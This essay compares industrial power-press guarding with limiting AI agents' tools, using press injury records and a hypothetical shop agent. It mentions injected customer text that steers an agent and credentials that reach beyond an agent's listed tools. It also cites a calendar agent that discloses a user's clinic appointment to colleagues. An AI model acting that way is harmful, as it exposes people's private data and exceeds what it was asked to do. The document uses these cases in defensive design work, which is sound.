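# Lessons from industrial machine guarding for constraining AI agents with tool access

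## How a power press injures people and how an AI agent does damage

Machine guarding keeps people clear of the moving parts of machinery through physical barriers, controls that stop a machine when somebody is in danger, and rules for cleaning and repair. The mechanical power press is one of the hardest machines to guard. It drives a ram carrying a die (a shaped metal tool) down onto a workpiece to cut or form it. Workers lost so many hands and fingers to presses in the early twentieth century that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Safety Code for Power Presses and Foot and Hand Presses* (1926) counted them among the most serious mechanical problems in accident prevention.

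An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over many steps. These tools may run commands, change data or send messages, so an agent that misunderstands its task can do harm before anyone checks its work. Press engineers spent decades on a similar problem. They fitted guards, moved the controls away from the dies, added light curtains and emergency stops, and had repair crews lock the power off. How useful their experience is to someone setting up an agent depends partly on how presses injure people and how agents do damage.

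### The press and its clutch

An electric motor turns a heavy flywheel, which stores energy and keeps spinning while the press is on. The ram stays still until the operator trips the press. The clutch then connects the flywheel to the crankshaft, which drives the ram down and back up once. The ram carries the upper die, and the lower die sits on the stationary bed. After the dies meet on the metal, the ram rises and a brake holds it while the operator removes the finished part and inserts the next piece. NIOSH's *Mechanical Power Press Safety Engineering Guide* (1976), a manual for factory safety staff from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, compares the action to a giant hammer striking with thousands of pounds of force.

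The space between the dies, called the point of operation, is where the press does its work and where most of the injuries happen. The danger varies during the stroke, and NIOSH points out that a hand is at risk when the dies are open and about to close. This is true whether the press makes a single stroke per trip, runs continuously, or moves down in short steps while somebody sets a die, and in each mode the flywheel has enough energy to crush a hand.

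Whether the operator can stop a stroke that has already begun depends on the clutch. A full-revolution clutch, once engaged, stays engaged until the crankshaft completes a full turn. If the operator notices a misplaced hand just after tripping the press, no button will stop the stroke. A part-revolution clutch can disengage at any point in the cycle. In most of these, compressed air engages the clutch and releases the brake. Venting the air disengages the clutch and applies the brake, so the ram stops partway down, though it keeps moving for a moment first.

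The type of clutch therefore determines which safeguards are worth fitting. A light curtain sends a stop signal when a hand enters the danger zone, but a full-revolution press cannot stop mid-cycle. *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations* (2007), a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) guide for small firms, states that such sensors will not work on these machines and that the operator needs protection for the whole cycle.

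Operators trip a press by foot or by hand. A foot pedal leaves both hands free, which can speed up the work, but it does nothing to keep them out of the dies. The usual hand control is a pair of separated palm buttons, and the press starts only when both are down. NIOSH's *Injuries and Amputations Resulting from Work with Mechanical Power Presses* (1987) explains that two buttons guarantee that both hands are outside the dies when the stroke begins, but do not control where the hands go in the next half second.

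### How the dies catch a hand

The 1926 code committee observed that a press injury requires both a reason for the hand to be between the dies and a reason for the ram to come down at that time. It sorted 132 finger injuries by these two causes, using files from an insurance company and the state of Wisconsin. In 113 of them the operator was feeding or removing material in the ordinary way, and in 82 the ram came down because the press was working normally. Both were true in 72 cases, so more than half of the injuries involved no mechanical fault, accidental trip or unusual task. In these cases the operator was a little late in pulling back, or reached in again to straighten a piece. The committee had picked files with enough detail to classify and warned that the sample was too small to show every minor cause, but the main pattern is clear.

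Reaching in after the stroke has begun is often close to a reflex. Two NIOSH researchers, Trump and Etherton, described "unmediated hand movements", in which the operator sees a crooked piece and reaches to correct it although the ram is already coming down. Palm buttons do not entirely prevent this. If they are too close to the dies, a quick operator can press both and still get a hand in before the dies meet, a hazard known as after-reach. NIOSH reported that the fastest hand on a press simulator moved at 3.6 metres per second, more than twice the speed used to calculate the US safety distance.

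In an accidental trip, by contrast, the hand is where it should be for loading, but the ram moves when it shouldn't. OSHA describes a worker who was making collars for wood stoves on an unguarded, pedal-operated press with a full-revolution clutch. He turned to drop scrap into a bin behind him, turned back, and accidentally stepped on the pedal while his hand was in the die area. He lost his left hand at the wrist. The 1926 committee noted that a falling object, a passing truck, or a stumbling colleague could also press the pedal.

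Speed makes this more likely. In a simulated job, Trump and Etherton found that unintended pedal presses rose sharply above 17.5 strokes a minute, or about one every three and a half seconds. The threshold will differ for other jobs. Foot-controlled presses accounted for about 62 percent of the press injuries that employers reported to OSHA between 1975 and 1983, but this share is weak evidence of relative danger without a count of how many presses of each kind were in use.

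Sometimes a press strokes again after a single trip. On older machines, a latch spring might break, or the pulley might seize on the shaft and turn the crankshaft with it. Electrical controls could also cause a repeat stroke, and OSHA's *Hazards Associated with the "Unintended (Double) Cycling" of Mechanical Power Presses* (2010) describes one case. The 60-ton press had a part-revolution clutch, two-hand controls at the legally required distance, and a presence-sensing device to stop the ram. A worker reached in without a tool to clear a jam, the press cycled a second time, and he lost three fingers.

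The same press had double-cycled four days earlier without hurting anyone. The maintenance staff had blamed a timer, replaced it and put the press back into service. After the injury, the press manufacturer's electrician found that the sensing device had been miswired because the diagram supplied with it was wrong. The press had two safeguards of an approved kind, but the underlying cause of the accident was a mistake in installing one of them.

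That worker was clearing a jam, a common reason for a hand to be in the dies outside normal feeding. Stuck material accounted for 14 of the 132 injuries in the 1926 sample. In seven of those the press was running normally, in five somebody tripped it by accident, and in two the machine was defective. A jam breaks the operator's rhythm and tempts the operator to reach in quickly, and a guard that works for ordinary feeding may not protect against that.

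Repair and cleaning differ from production work because the person enters the danger zone on purpose and may stay there a while. The worst of the press cases in OSHA's guide began with an instruction to halt production temporarily. The operator decided to deal with a hydraulic leak, and the helper to clean out metal chips. The operator started the press and moved the ram so that he could fit a cardboard shield against the leaking fluid, while the helper's head was between the dies. Neither man was doing production work, so the safeguards designed for it gave them little protection. Cutting the power is not always enough, because a raised ram can fall under its own weight.

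### Four sets of rules

Work on an American safety code for power presses began in 1920 with the National Safety Council as sponsor, and the first version was approved on 13 November 1922, according to the foreword of the New Jersey Department of Labor and Industry's *Rules and Regulations Governing Safe Operation of Power Presses* (1950). It was a consensus code with no legal force of its own. By the 1926 revision, the committee included press makers, manufacturers, insurers and state officials, and it intended the code partly as a model for state authorities. New Jersey based its own rules on the code.

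Britain's Power Presses Regulations of 1965 introduced examinations by a competent person every six months, according to the minister Peter Bottomley in Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The regulations applied to mechanical presses with a flywheel and clutch and to mechanical press brakes, which bend sheet metal (written answer, Hansard, 1986).

The United States got a national press standard in 1971, when OSHA turned that year's edition of the consensus code into federal regulation. OSHA's *Mechanical power presses* requires employers to provide a guard or a safeguarding device on every press operation, and to make sure people use it, unless the opening between the dies is a quarter of an inch or less. It also sets separate requirements for the two clutch types. In *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021), OSHA was still asking the public whether to bring the standard into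 line with newer editions of the code.

Rules for repair came last. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout); Machinery, Equipment Maintenance; Final Rule* (1989) covered lockout/tagout, which means isolating a machine from its energy during servicing, with a lock that prevents a restart or a tag that forbids one. The rule requires a lock wherever the equipment can take one, unless the employer can show that a tag protects people fully. After employers asked for more time, OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy; Lockout/Tagout; Suspension of Effective Date* (1989) moved the start from the end of October to 2 January 1990. The appendix to the 1926 code already included an instruction for die setters to disconnect the power and lock or block the switch open, 63 years before federal law made this a general requirement.

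### The agent and its tools

Like a power press, an AI agent works in a repeating cycle. An ordinary program sends the language model a block of text containing the task, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, change data or contact another system. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the record, such as a file, an error message or a table of orders, and sends the updated text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, a limit is reached or somebody stops it.

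Suppose a small company sells bicycle parts online and has an AI agent to maintain the shop. The agent can read and write the shop's code, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), deploy a new version of the site, and email customers. It can also change the production database, which holds the live orders and customer records. One morning the owner types, "Some people paid for shipping twice, please fix it."

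A successful run might take thirty tool calls. The agent searches the code for the shipping calculation, finds the error, edits a file and runs the tests. It then deploys the corrected version, looks up the affected orders, marks them for a refund and writes to the customers.

A bad run can look almost identical to a good one. Suppose the database query returns every order since March instead of the few hundred with a double charge. The agent then refunds thousands of people who are owed nothing and sends each of them an apology. The database, the payment system and the mail service have each correctly carried out a valid request. Other bad runs start from a vague instruction, a test database mistaken for the real one, or text in a customer's message written to steer the agent.

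The model outputs only text, which changes nothing until the surrounding program acts on it. The power to change things comes from credentials, meaning the keys, tokens and accounts that give the agent authority on another system. The shop's database checks whether the account may alter orders, regardless of whether a person or an agent is using it. A list of tools can therefore understate what an agent can do. A shell command runs with the permissions of the account behind it, so if that account can open a file containing the password to the payment system, the agent has access to the payment system too, even if nobody intended it.

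Controls can apply at several points around a tool call. The owner decides which tools and credentials the agent gets before the task starts. Once the agent requests a call, the surrounding program can hold it until a person approves it (a permission prompt) or until other software allows or blocks it (an automatic action check). The owner can also set an allow rule, which lets a whole class of calls through without a prompt.

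While a call is running, a sandbox can limit which files, networks and systems it touches. Someone may also be able to interrupt the call, although many calls finish faster than a person can read them. Afterwards, people can go through the logs, restore the database from a backup, redeploy the old version of the site, withdraw a credential, or use a kill switch to halt the agent and the work it has started. How much these remedies recover varies from tool to tool. The shop can put its old code back in a minute or two, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read.

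### Fixed motion and chosen action

The ram of a power press moves down and up along the same path on every stroke, so the place where it can crush a hand is known before anyone switches it on. The press injures only people who reach in, usually the operator and occasionally a helper. A safety engineer can therefore draw the danger zone on a plan of the machine and work out how to keep people out of it.

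An agent chooses its actions. Its next call depends on the task, the results of earlier calls and how the model interprets them, so two runs of the same request may use the same five tools differently. Its actions also reach people who are nowhere near the controls, and the harm tends to fall on them. A customer of the bicycle shop who gets a wrong refund or a false notice may not know that the shop uses an agent. For the shop's owner, the equivalent of the danger zone is everything the agent's credentials let it access, and it grows whenever somebody grants it another credential.

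## What the injury records show about press rules

Britain and the United States both counted power press injuries for decades, and the counts fell by more than 90% in both countries. Both had press safety rules, and the British figures support crediting the rules with part of the fall. The American figures are of little use for judging the rules' effect, because the reports are incomplete and nobody knows how many presses were in use.

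### The British figures

The British series covers accidents at the tools of power presses and press brakes that employers reported to the factory inspectorate. Most of the figures come from annual surveys, which the government stopped after 1974. It collected comparable data in 1979 and 1983, as a minister explained in Hansard (1989), and a later answer in Hansard adds a figure for 1985. The series ends in 1985 because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, did not list presses separately in its injury databases. The table combines these answers with the earlier years in Hansard (1986) and compares each year with 1964, the highest in the series.

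| Year | Reported accidents | Share of the 1964 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 235 | 47% |
| 1962 | 299 | 60% |
| 1963 | 350 | 70% |
| 1964 | 498 | 100% |
| 1965 | 441 | 89% |
| 1966 | 342 | 69% |
| 1967 | 230 | 46% |
| 1968 | 234 | 47% |
| 1969 | 245 | 49% |
| 1970 | 203 | 41% |
| 1971 | 159 | 32% |
| 1972 | 153 | 31% |
| 1973 | 152 | 31% |
| 1974 | 145 | 29% |
| 1979 | 48 | 10% |
| 1983 | 27 | 5% |
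| 1985 | 25 | 5% |

The surveys did not record severity, so a lost hand and a badly cut finger each add one to the total.

### What the 1965 regulations required

The Minister of Labour made the Power Presses Regulations on 19 July 1965, and they came into force on 20 July 1966. According to a summary in The London Gazette (1965), only competent and properly trained people could prepare a press for use. The regulations required safety devices to be inspected and tested each time the tools were set or reset, and also before or during every shift. Presses and their safety devices also had to be examined periodically and carry identification marks.

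Ministers later emphasised the periodic examination, a six-monthly check by a competent person. The regulations set no qualifications for this person and left the courts to decide who was competent, according to Hansard (1988). Examiners were generally expected to have enough knowledge and experience of the machine to find defects and judge how serious they were. Some worked for insurance companies. It is hard to establish how well examiners did the job, since the HSE could not tell Parliament how many competent persons it had prosecuted (Hansard, 1989).

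The check after tool setting dealt with guarding problems caused by die changes. Changing a die often means moving or removing the guard, and a guard that fitted the last die may leave a gap around the next one. NIOSH later warned that two-hand controls and presence-sensing devices may also end up in the wrong position after a die change. An examiner who visits twice a year is unlikely to catch such problems before someone uses the press.

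Britain kept both kinds of check when it replaced the regulations in 1998. The current rule, *Thorough examination of power presses, guards and protection devices*, allows twelve months between examinations if a press has only fixed guards and six months otherwise. It also requires an examination after any exceptional event that could have made the press unsafe, and the employer must repair any defect before using the press again. HSE guidance now calls for the frequent check within the first four hours of each working period, and again whenever tool setting has disturbed a guard.

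### How much of the fall the rules explain

In 1984 the minister Peter Bottomley defended the six-monthly examinations by pointing to the substantial reduction in accidents since 1965. The timing supports him less clearly than he implied. Accidents fell from 498 in 1964 to 441 in 1965, before any of the duties had legal force. They fell to 342 in 1966, when the duties applied for a little over five months, and to 230 in 1967, the first full year. Some employers probably acted early, since they had a year's notice. But the 1967 figure is also almost the same as the one for 1956, so the rules seem to have halved accidents if the comparison starts in the mid-1960s, but only to have reversed a recent rise if it starts in 1956.

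Part of that rise came from better reporting. A government survey found that employers were not reporting about 40 percent of the factory accidents they should have, according to Hansard's *Factories Act 1961 accidents* (1963). A second survey, in April 1964, found that 38 percent went unreported. Convictions for failing to report accidents or industrial diseases rose from 120 in 1963 to 419 in 1964, as Hansard's *Factory accidents* (1965) records.

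Under this pressure, reported accidents of every kind rose by 31.5 percent in 1964, to 268,648, according to the Ministry of Labour Gazette (1965). A minister had already said in Hansard (1964) that the recent increases might be largely due to efforts to improve reporting. Another answer in Hansard (1964) attributed part of the rise to more people working longer hours. Press accidents rose by 42 percent in the same year, somewhat more than the total, so there may have been a real increase as well as better reporting.

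Better reporting raises the number of recorded accidents, so it can't explain why press accidents fell after 1964. The total for all accidents gives no sign that employers had returned to underreporting, which could have lowered the press count. That total kept rising, to 296,610 in 1966 and 304,016 in 1967 (Hansard, 1968).

Dividing press accidents by all reported accidents roughly corrects for changes in reporting and in how busy the factories were. Presses accounted for 17.1 of every 10,000 reported accidents in 1963, 18.5 in 1964, 11.5 in 1966 and 7.6 in 1967. The correction is imperfect because the total includes building sites and docks, and because a severed finger is probably harder for an employer to hide than a strained back. Even so, the total grew by only 13 percent between 1964 and 1967 while press accidents fell by more than half, so something specific to presses had changed.

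The regulations are one possible explanation, and the *Power Press Safety Code*, which a standing committee on press safety published late in 1965, is another. The Ministry of Labour Gazette reported that the code covered the design of brakes, clutches and electrical controls as well as the construction of guards. In the code's foreword, the Chief Inspector of Factories wrote that safety depended on the press moving correctly and under reliable control, not only on the fencing around it. A firm that overhauled its presses in 1966 could have been following the code, the regulations or both, and the accident figures cannot show how much each contributed.

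The records also can't show which part of the regulations prevented the most injuries. In the American sample of 1926, most of the injuries happened on presses that were working normally. If British presses of the 1960s were similar, checking at every shift that the guard was in place may have prevented more injuries than inspecting for worn parts every six months. Nobody seems to have collected the data to settle this.

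Changes in employment explain little of what happened in the 1960s. The industry group that the Gazette calls "metal goods not elsewhere specified" grew by less than 4 percent, from about 546,000 workers in mid-1963 to 566,000 in mid-1964, in a year when press accidents rose by 42 percent. Lost jobs alone could explain the fall from 498 to 230 only if more than half of the country's press work had disappeared in three years, and British engineering suffered no such collapse in that decade.

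The later fall is harder to interpret. Accidents stayed roughly level from 1967 to 1969, declined to 145 by 1974, and then dropped by two thirds in the next five years, when the regulations were already old. Regular examinations may have worked slowly, by causing factories to scrap worn-out presses. Factories may also have fed more of their presses automatically, or replaced them with hydraulic presses, on which injuries would not appear in the series. The recession of the early 1980s then reduced press work.

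The series has no accompanying count of British presses or press operators, so there is no way to tell how much each of these explanations contributed. The regulations and the design code together probably account for a large part of the fall between 1964 and 1967, but the evidence is far too weak to credit them with the whole fall to 27 accidents in 1983.

### The American reports

US employers must report every point-of-operation injury on a mechanical power press to OSHA within 30 days. NIOSH counted 2,908 such injuries for 1975 to 1983, 49 percent of which involved an amputation. OSHA (2004), a review of part of the press standard, listed 774 accidents for 1995 to 2000, including 384 amputations and one death. According to its 2021 request for comments, OSHA received reports of only 204 incidents for 2007 to 2015, with 37 in the first year and 14 in the last.

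These figures average about 323 a year in the first period, 129 in the second and 23 in the third. They are little use for judging the effect of the 1971 standard, because the series begins four years after OSHA adopted it. Amputations made up almost the same share of injuries in the first two periods, so the injuries were no less severe in the second. The third period's share isn't comparable, because OSHA counted each damaged finger as a separate injury. Counted this way, the 204 incidents produced 388 injuries, including 219 amputations of a finger or fingertip.

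The reports also miss many injuries. The 2004 review noted that its figures left out some reports filed with local and state offices, and that some employers had probably not complied at all. It compared the roughly 120 reports a year with a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate of about 6,000 injuries a year on all presses except printing presses between 1992 and 1999.

This fifty-fold gap overstates the undercount because the survey covers many machines that the press standard does not, including hydraulic presses, press brakes and assembly presses. In 1996, nearly half of the survey's injuries were on presses of unspecified type. Such records may also include injuries unrelated to the dies. Among 1,411 press injury claims in Oregon between 1982 and 2001, 241 were for overexertion and 61 for contact with extreme temperatures.

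A rough calculation suggests that the undercount was still large. OSHA estimated that large mechanical presses made up 9.5 percent of US press production between 1996 and 2002. If they caused the same share of the 6,000 injuries, they would have caused about 570 a year, nearly five times the number reported. The true share could easily be higher or lower, since presses stay in use for decades and some types are more dangerous than others.

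There is a similar gap in the amputation figures for the earlier period. The reports to OSHA imply about 160 press amputations a year from 1975 to 1983, whereas the Bureau's figures put the number among power press operators between 1,600 and 2,000. Here too, the Bureau's category included more than mechanical presses.

Both sources at least show a decline. The Bureau's figure for all non-printing presses was 1,172 injuries a year between 2011 and 2016, about 80 percent below the level of the 1990s. Reports to OSHA fell by about the same proportion. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the later survey figure includes only injuries that kept people off work, but it does make it less likely that employers had simply stopped sending in reports.

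The newest amputation figures come from a separate rule, in force since 2015, that requires employers to report any work-related amputation within 24 hours. OSHA received about 8,200 of these reports from all industries between 2015 and 2017. In 2015, manufacturers of fabricated metal products reported 246 amputations under this rule, while employers in all industries filed 14 incident reports under the press rule. OSHA's summary does not list the machines involved, so it is unknown how many of these amputations happened on power presses.

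### Causes of the American injuries

OSHA also sorted the reports for 1994 to 2001 by cause. The columns for the two clutch types do not add up to the totals, presumably because some employers did not say which type they had.

| Cause | Total | Full-revolution clutch | Part-revolution clutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed safeguard | 193 | 78 | 87 |
| Accidental trip | 138 | 62 | 54 |
| Scrap removal | 136 | 56 | 66 |
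| Safeguard failure | 135 | 57 | 60 |
| Other | 124 | 45 | 60 |
| No safeguard | 99 | 53 | 31 |
| Repeated stroke | 73 | 45 | 17 |
| Press failure | 33 | 6 | 23 |

Bypassing was the most common cause, at about a fifth of the total. Employers blamed a missing, bypassed or broken safeguard in 427 of the 931 entries, or nearly half. Judging a press by the equipment fitted to it can therefore be misleading, because a press with a bypassed light curtain looks well protected on an inventory.

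OSHA warned that employers did not describe causes consistently. The categories also overlap, because some name a task, such as scrap removal, and others name a condition of the machine, such as a bypassed safeguard. If an operator was injured reaching in for scrap after somebody had switched off the light curtain, the injury could be counted in either category. The reports also came from employers, who may have preferred some explanations to others, since a bypassed safeguard can put the blame on the operator and a missing one points to the employer.

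The two clutch types differ most in injuries from repeated strokes, with 45 on full-revolution presses and 17 on part-revolution presses. OSHA estimated in 1988 that each type made up about half of the mechanical presses in use, and part-revolution presses tended to replace full-revolution ones after that. If the estimate was right, full-revolution presses were a minority by the late 1990s but still had most of the repeated-stroke injuries, which suggests that they were more prone to them. The injury counts alone would not support this inference, because they don't show how common each type was.

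### Injuries per press

For most comparisons, there is no estimate of how many machines of each kind were in use. In the reports for 1975 to 1983, 1,801 injuries (62 percent) happened on foot-operated presses and 876 (30 percent) on hand-operated ones. If factories had equal numbers of each, the injury rate per press was about twice as high with a foot pedal as with a pair of palm buttons. If two thirds of the presses had pedals, the rates were about the same. If four fifths had pedals, the hand-operated presses had about twice the rate.

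Even with a count of the presses, injuries per million strokes would be a better measure than injuries per press, because a press that runs two shifts a day gives its operator many more chances of injury than one that runs only on Fridays. A fair test would also compare pedals and buttons on the same kind of job. Factories may have kept pedals for jobs in which the operator has to hold the piece near the dies, and those jobs would be riskier whatever the control. The reports also record the type of guard and the method of feeding. The 2004 review acknowledged that, without knowing how many presses had each type of control, guard or feeding, OSHA could not say whether any of them had a disproportionate number of accidents.

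The same difficulty affects the trend. NIOSH used census data to estimate that there were 151,000 mechanical press operators in 1980. OSHA's estimate for 2004 was around 40,000. Dividing the average number of reported injuries by these figures gives about 2.1 injuries a year per 1,000 operators in the first period and 3.2 in the late 1990s. The number of injuries fell by 60 percent, yet the rate appears to have risen. The two workforce estimates used different methods, so the increase may not be real, but the falling count does not prove that the work became safer either. NIOSH told OSHA that the rate of press amputations was 6 to 7 per 1,000 workers and did not change significantly between 1992 and 2000.

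Researchers could compare groups of workers where they had both injury counts and operator numbers. Using compensation claims from 29 states, NIOSH found that young male press operators had 1.91 amputations per 1,000, compared with 1.58 for all other operators. In Ohio, which kept its records differently, the rates were 4.09 and 1.41. The researchers were following up a finding that young men have faster hands, and they considered the difference consistent with that explanation but not proof of it.

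The Oregon claims are hard to interpret without knowing how many operators there were. Of the 1,411 people injured, 631 were in their first year on the job. Specialists who investigated press accidents told OSHA that newcomers were often untrained, which may well explain their injuries. But OSHA pointed out that there may also be more newcomers than veterans among press workers, so they would have more injuries even if everybody faced the same risk. Only about half of the injured were machine operators, and the rest included labourers and repair workers, so a safeguard that protects only the person at the controls leaves out many of the people who get hurt.

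### Records of agent incidents

Statistics on AI agent incidents are less developed than the reports on press injuries were in 1975. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gather cases largely from news coverage. They cover all kinds of AI systems, from driving software to faked videos, and only some of the cases involve agents with access to tools. The collections may include a case in which a company's agent deletes a database in public view, but probably not one in which an agent sends forty wrong refunds and the company quietly corrects them.

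Both collections count cases but don't record how many agents were running or how many tool calls they made. If agent incidents double from one year to the next, the agents may have become more dangerous, companies may be using twice as many of them, or journalists may be paying more attention. The British figures for 1964 were ambiguous in the same way, but the total for all reported accidents allowed at least a rough correction.

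Nobody counted the strokes of every press in Ohio, but the program around an agent can log every tool call, so the owner of the bicycle shop can calculate the rate of harm per call with little extra work. Suppose that in three months the agent makes 50,000 calls under allow rules and another 1,000 that the owner approves at permission prompts. The owner later traces ten harmful actions to the first group and five to the second. The allow rules let through twice as many harmful actions, but the calls the owner approved did harm 25 times as often.

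The prompts may still be useful, because the approved calls were riskier to begin with, just as the work on foot-operated presses may have been. The owner presumably set up the prompts for refunds, deployments and mass emails, while most of the calls under allow rules only read a file or run a test. To learn whether approval helps, the owner would have to compare refunds that went through a prompt with similar refunds that did not. The number of refunds is also a better denominator than the number of calls, because reading a thousand extra files makes an agent appear safer per call without making it any safer.

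Harmful actions are harder to count accurately. The log records each refund, but somebody has to notice when the shop owed the customer nothing, and customers rarely complain about unexpected money. The owner could check a random sample of refunds each month. If the checks begin in the same month as a new safeguard, however, known mistakes may increase even though the agent is making fewer.

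## Listing harmful actions and removing those the agent does not need

The owner of the bicycle shop can measure how well a safeguard works by the rate of harm per refund. Before the agent runs, though, the owner makes a more basic choice about which tools and credentials to give it. Machine designers make the same kind of choice before they design a guard.

### Design first, then guards, then warnings

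Designers first try to remove a hazard by changing the machine. If some danger remains, they add guards and safeguarding devices, then use warnings, manuals and training for any risk still left. European Union law, as reproduced by the Italian technical information service Certifico, requires manufacturers to apply these principles "in the order given" and to allow for misuse they could reasonably foresee.

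The general international standard for machine design, ISO 12100, follows the same order. The current edition dates from 2010, and a third draft of its replacement went to ballot on 20 July 2026, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026). An earlier draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has the designer assess the risks before choosing any measures, by determining the limits of the machine, identifying the hazards and estimating the risk from each. The draft's methods for designing out a hazard include loading and unloading the machine automatically and moving setting and maintenance points outside the danger zone. Its clause on identifying hazards also adds a reference to the changing behaviour of applied AI.

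The order makes sense because each step down the list depends on more things going right. If an automatic feeder places the sheet, the operator has no reason to reach between the dies during normal production. A guard works as long as somebody refits it properly after every die change, while a warning sign works only if the operator remembers it in the half second when a piece slips.

Taking a tool or credential away from an agent removes the hazard. Sandboxes, permission prompts and automatic action checks correspond to guards and safeguarding devices. A line in the agent's instructions, such as "never delete customer records", is a warning, because it works only if the model follows it.

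### What a fixed guard has to prevent

A fixed guard is a barrier attached to the press frame, the bed or the die. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.217 Mechanical Power Presses, Clarifications* (1978), a directive to the agency's regional offices, treats a properly built guard as the surest protection for the operator. The guard keeps fingers out even when the press is idle, so it doesn't depend on a sensor or a brake working in time.

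Under OSHA's rule for metal presses in the United States, a guard must prevent anyone from getting a hand or finger into the point of operation "through, over, under or around" it. The metal still has to get in, so the rule allows openings and limits their width according to their distance from the danger. An opening half an inch to an inch and a half away may be up to a quarter of an inch wide. One more than 17½ inches away may be up to 2⅛ inches wide, because fingers that fit through it won't reach the dies.

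The guard must not create a new place where moving parts can pinch a hand, and its fasteners must be hard for the operator to remove. Before releasing the job for production, somebody should also check that a hand can't get in. The employer may use an enclosure that fails the test only together with a safeguarding device that would be acceptable on its own.

The same test suits an agent because it involves starting from the harm and tracing back every path to it. Suppose the shop's owner removes a tool called "delete order" but leaves the agent a shell whose account can read the database password. The agent can still use that password to delete every order. This setup fails the standard of the press rule, as would a guard that covers the front of the dies but leaves the sides open.

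### The American attempt to keep hands out of the dies

In 1971 the United States tried to apply the first step of the order, designing the hazard out, to every mechanical power press in the country. The consensus standard that became federal law that year required guards and also gave employers until 31 August 1974 to eliminate the need for operators to put their hands or fingers in the point of operation. People called this second requirement "no hands in dies".

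In *AFL-CIO v. Brennan*, the federal appeals judge Gibbons (1975) set out the history of a requirement that in practice ruled out feeding presses by hand. Trade unions had challenged its withdrawal. The requirement applied in addition to the duty to guard the press. A factory had to use automatic or semi-automatic feeding, or give the operator tongs or a similar hand tool. The committee that wrote the standard had expected to issue voluntary guidance. It approved the standard in February 1971, and the Secretary of Labor made it compulsory by the end of May.

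The US Chamber of Commerce and Organization Resources Counselors petitioned the Secretary to revoke the requirement. They argued that guards and devices already protected the operator and that redesigning the presses would cost a great deal for little extra safety. At the 1974 hearing, the companies that used presses backed revocation, while the unions and the companies that built presses opposed it. The Secretary revoked the requirement on 3 December 1974, about three months after the deadline.

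He gave six reasons, several of which apply to agents as well:

- The requirement did not physically stop anyone from reaching in. Many operators earned piece rates, and hand tools slowed them down. In one test at Honeywell, feeding with hand tools halved output.
- Accident statistics did not show whether the requirement worked better than good guards and devices.
- Many employers had shown that an operator could feed a press by hand safely behind such guards and devices.
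- Automatic feeders had moving parts of their own that could injure people.
- The technology did not exist for every job. Some evidence put the share of press operations that automatic feeding could not handle as high as 47 percent, because the pieces were too large, small, bulky or flimsy.
- The cost was prohibitive. Estimates for modifying a press ran from $1,500 to $35,000, and new dies would cost 12 to 25 percent more than dies for hand feeding.

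Neither side had much evidence on safety. Honeywell reported 2 million hours of hand-fed work over 12 years without a point-of-operation injury, and another company, Wiremold, reported 3.19 billion strokes over 14 years without one. These records show that hand feeding can be safe in a well-run factory, but they provide little evidence about ordinary factories, since a company with a bad record had no reason to send it in.

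The insurer Liberty Mutual had studied 389 press accidents, which were not a random sample. In 135 of them, the press had no guard or device. In another 205, it had one that was unused, inadequate, or badly fitted, adjusted or maintained. The remaining 49 happened during setting up, testing and repair. If a designer removes the hazard, there is no guard to fail in the ways that account for those 205 accidents, which is an argument for the 1971 requirement. But the study did not count the presses working safely with each kind of protection, so it could not show how much safer the requirement would have made them.

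The court accepted that evidence supported each of the six reasons but still sent the decision back for a fuller explanation. Gibbons objected that the Secretary had treated "no hands in dies" and guarding as alternatives, although the 1971 standard required both. Nobody had compared guards alone with guards plus the no-hands requirement. The Secretary had also not explained why a rule that was impossible for some jobs should be dropped for all of them, when many jobs could meet it and the law allowed exceptions for the rest.

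The general requirement did not return. In its 1978 directive, OSHA still called it a goal for the industry but preferred one properly designed, maintained and supervised safeguard on each press. OSHA's current rule keeps one part of the requirement: employers must supply hand tools for freeing stuck work and scrap, and must enforce their use, so that nobody needs to reach in to free it.

Cost is a weaker objection for an agent than it was for a press, because the shop's owner can remove a tool by changing a setting and restore it for a single job, whereas a stamping company had to buy new dies. But some jobs require the dangerous ability, just as workers had to place some pieces of metal in the press by hand. The judge's complaint about all-or-nothing rules therefore applies to agents too, and the owner has to decide tool by tool.

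### Listing tools and rating the worst outcome

The owner first lists every tool the agent has and every system each tool's credentials can reach. Listing the systems takes longer, especially for the shell, which has every permission of the account it runs under.

For each tool, the owner then writes down the worst outcome a valid call could produce and rates its severity and reversibility. Severity covers how many people the mistake affects, how much money it costs them and how private the information is. Reversibility covers how long the repair takes and what can't be recovered. Rating reversibility would add little for a press, since an amputation is permanent, but it is often the deciding factor for an agent. The owner can correct a wrong price on the site, for example, but can't recall an email.

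A standard risk assessment would also estimate how likely each outcome is. The shop has no good basis for that, because public records of agent incidents don't include the number of tool calls and the owner's log is only a few months old. Sorting by the worst outcome avoids inventing a probability, but it makes an agent look more dangerous than it usually is. The owner should therefore use the result to decide how much care a tool gets rather than whether to use an agent.

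If an outcome is severe and irreversible, the owner removes the tool unless the agent's main job depends on it. If the outcome is severe but reversible, the owner can keep a narrower version of the tool and rehearse the repair, because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete. Tools with mild, reversible outcomes can stay.

### Harm from combinations of tools

Listing tools one at a time misses harm that comes from using two of them together. Reading an order and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that does both can send one customer's address to another. Engineers in aviation and self-driving vehicles use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for this kind of problem by examining how the parts of a system interact, even when every part is working correctly.

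In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) proposed using STPA on agents. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change an event and send email. A user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a work meeting. Without any tool malfunction or attack, the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why, disclosing the appointment.

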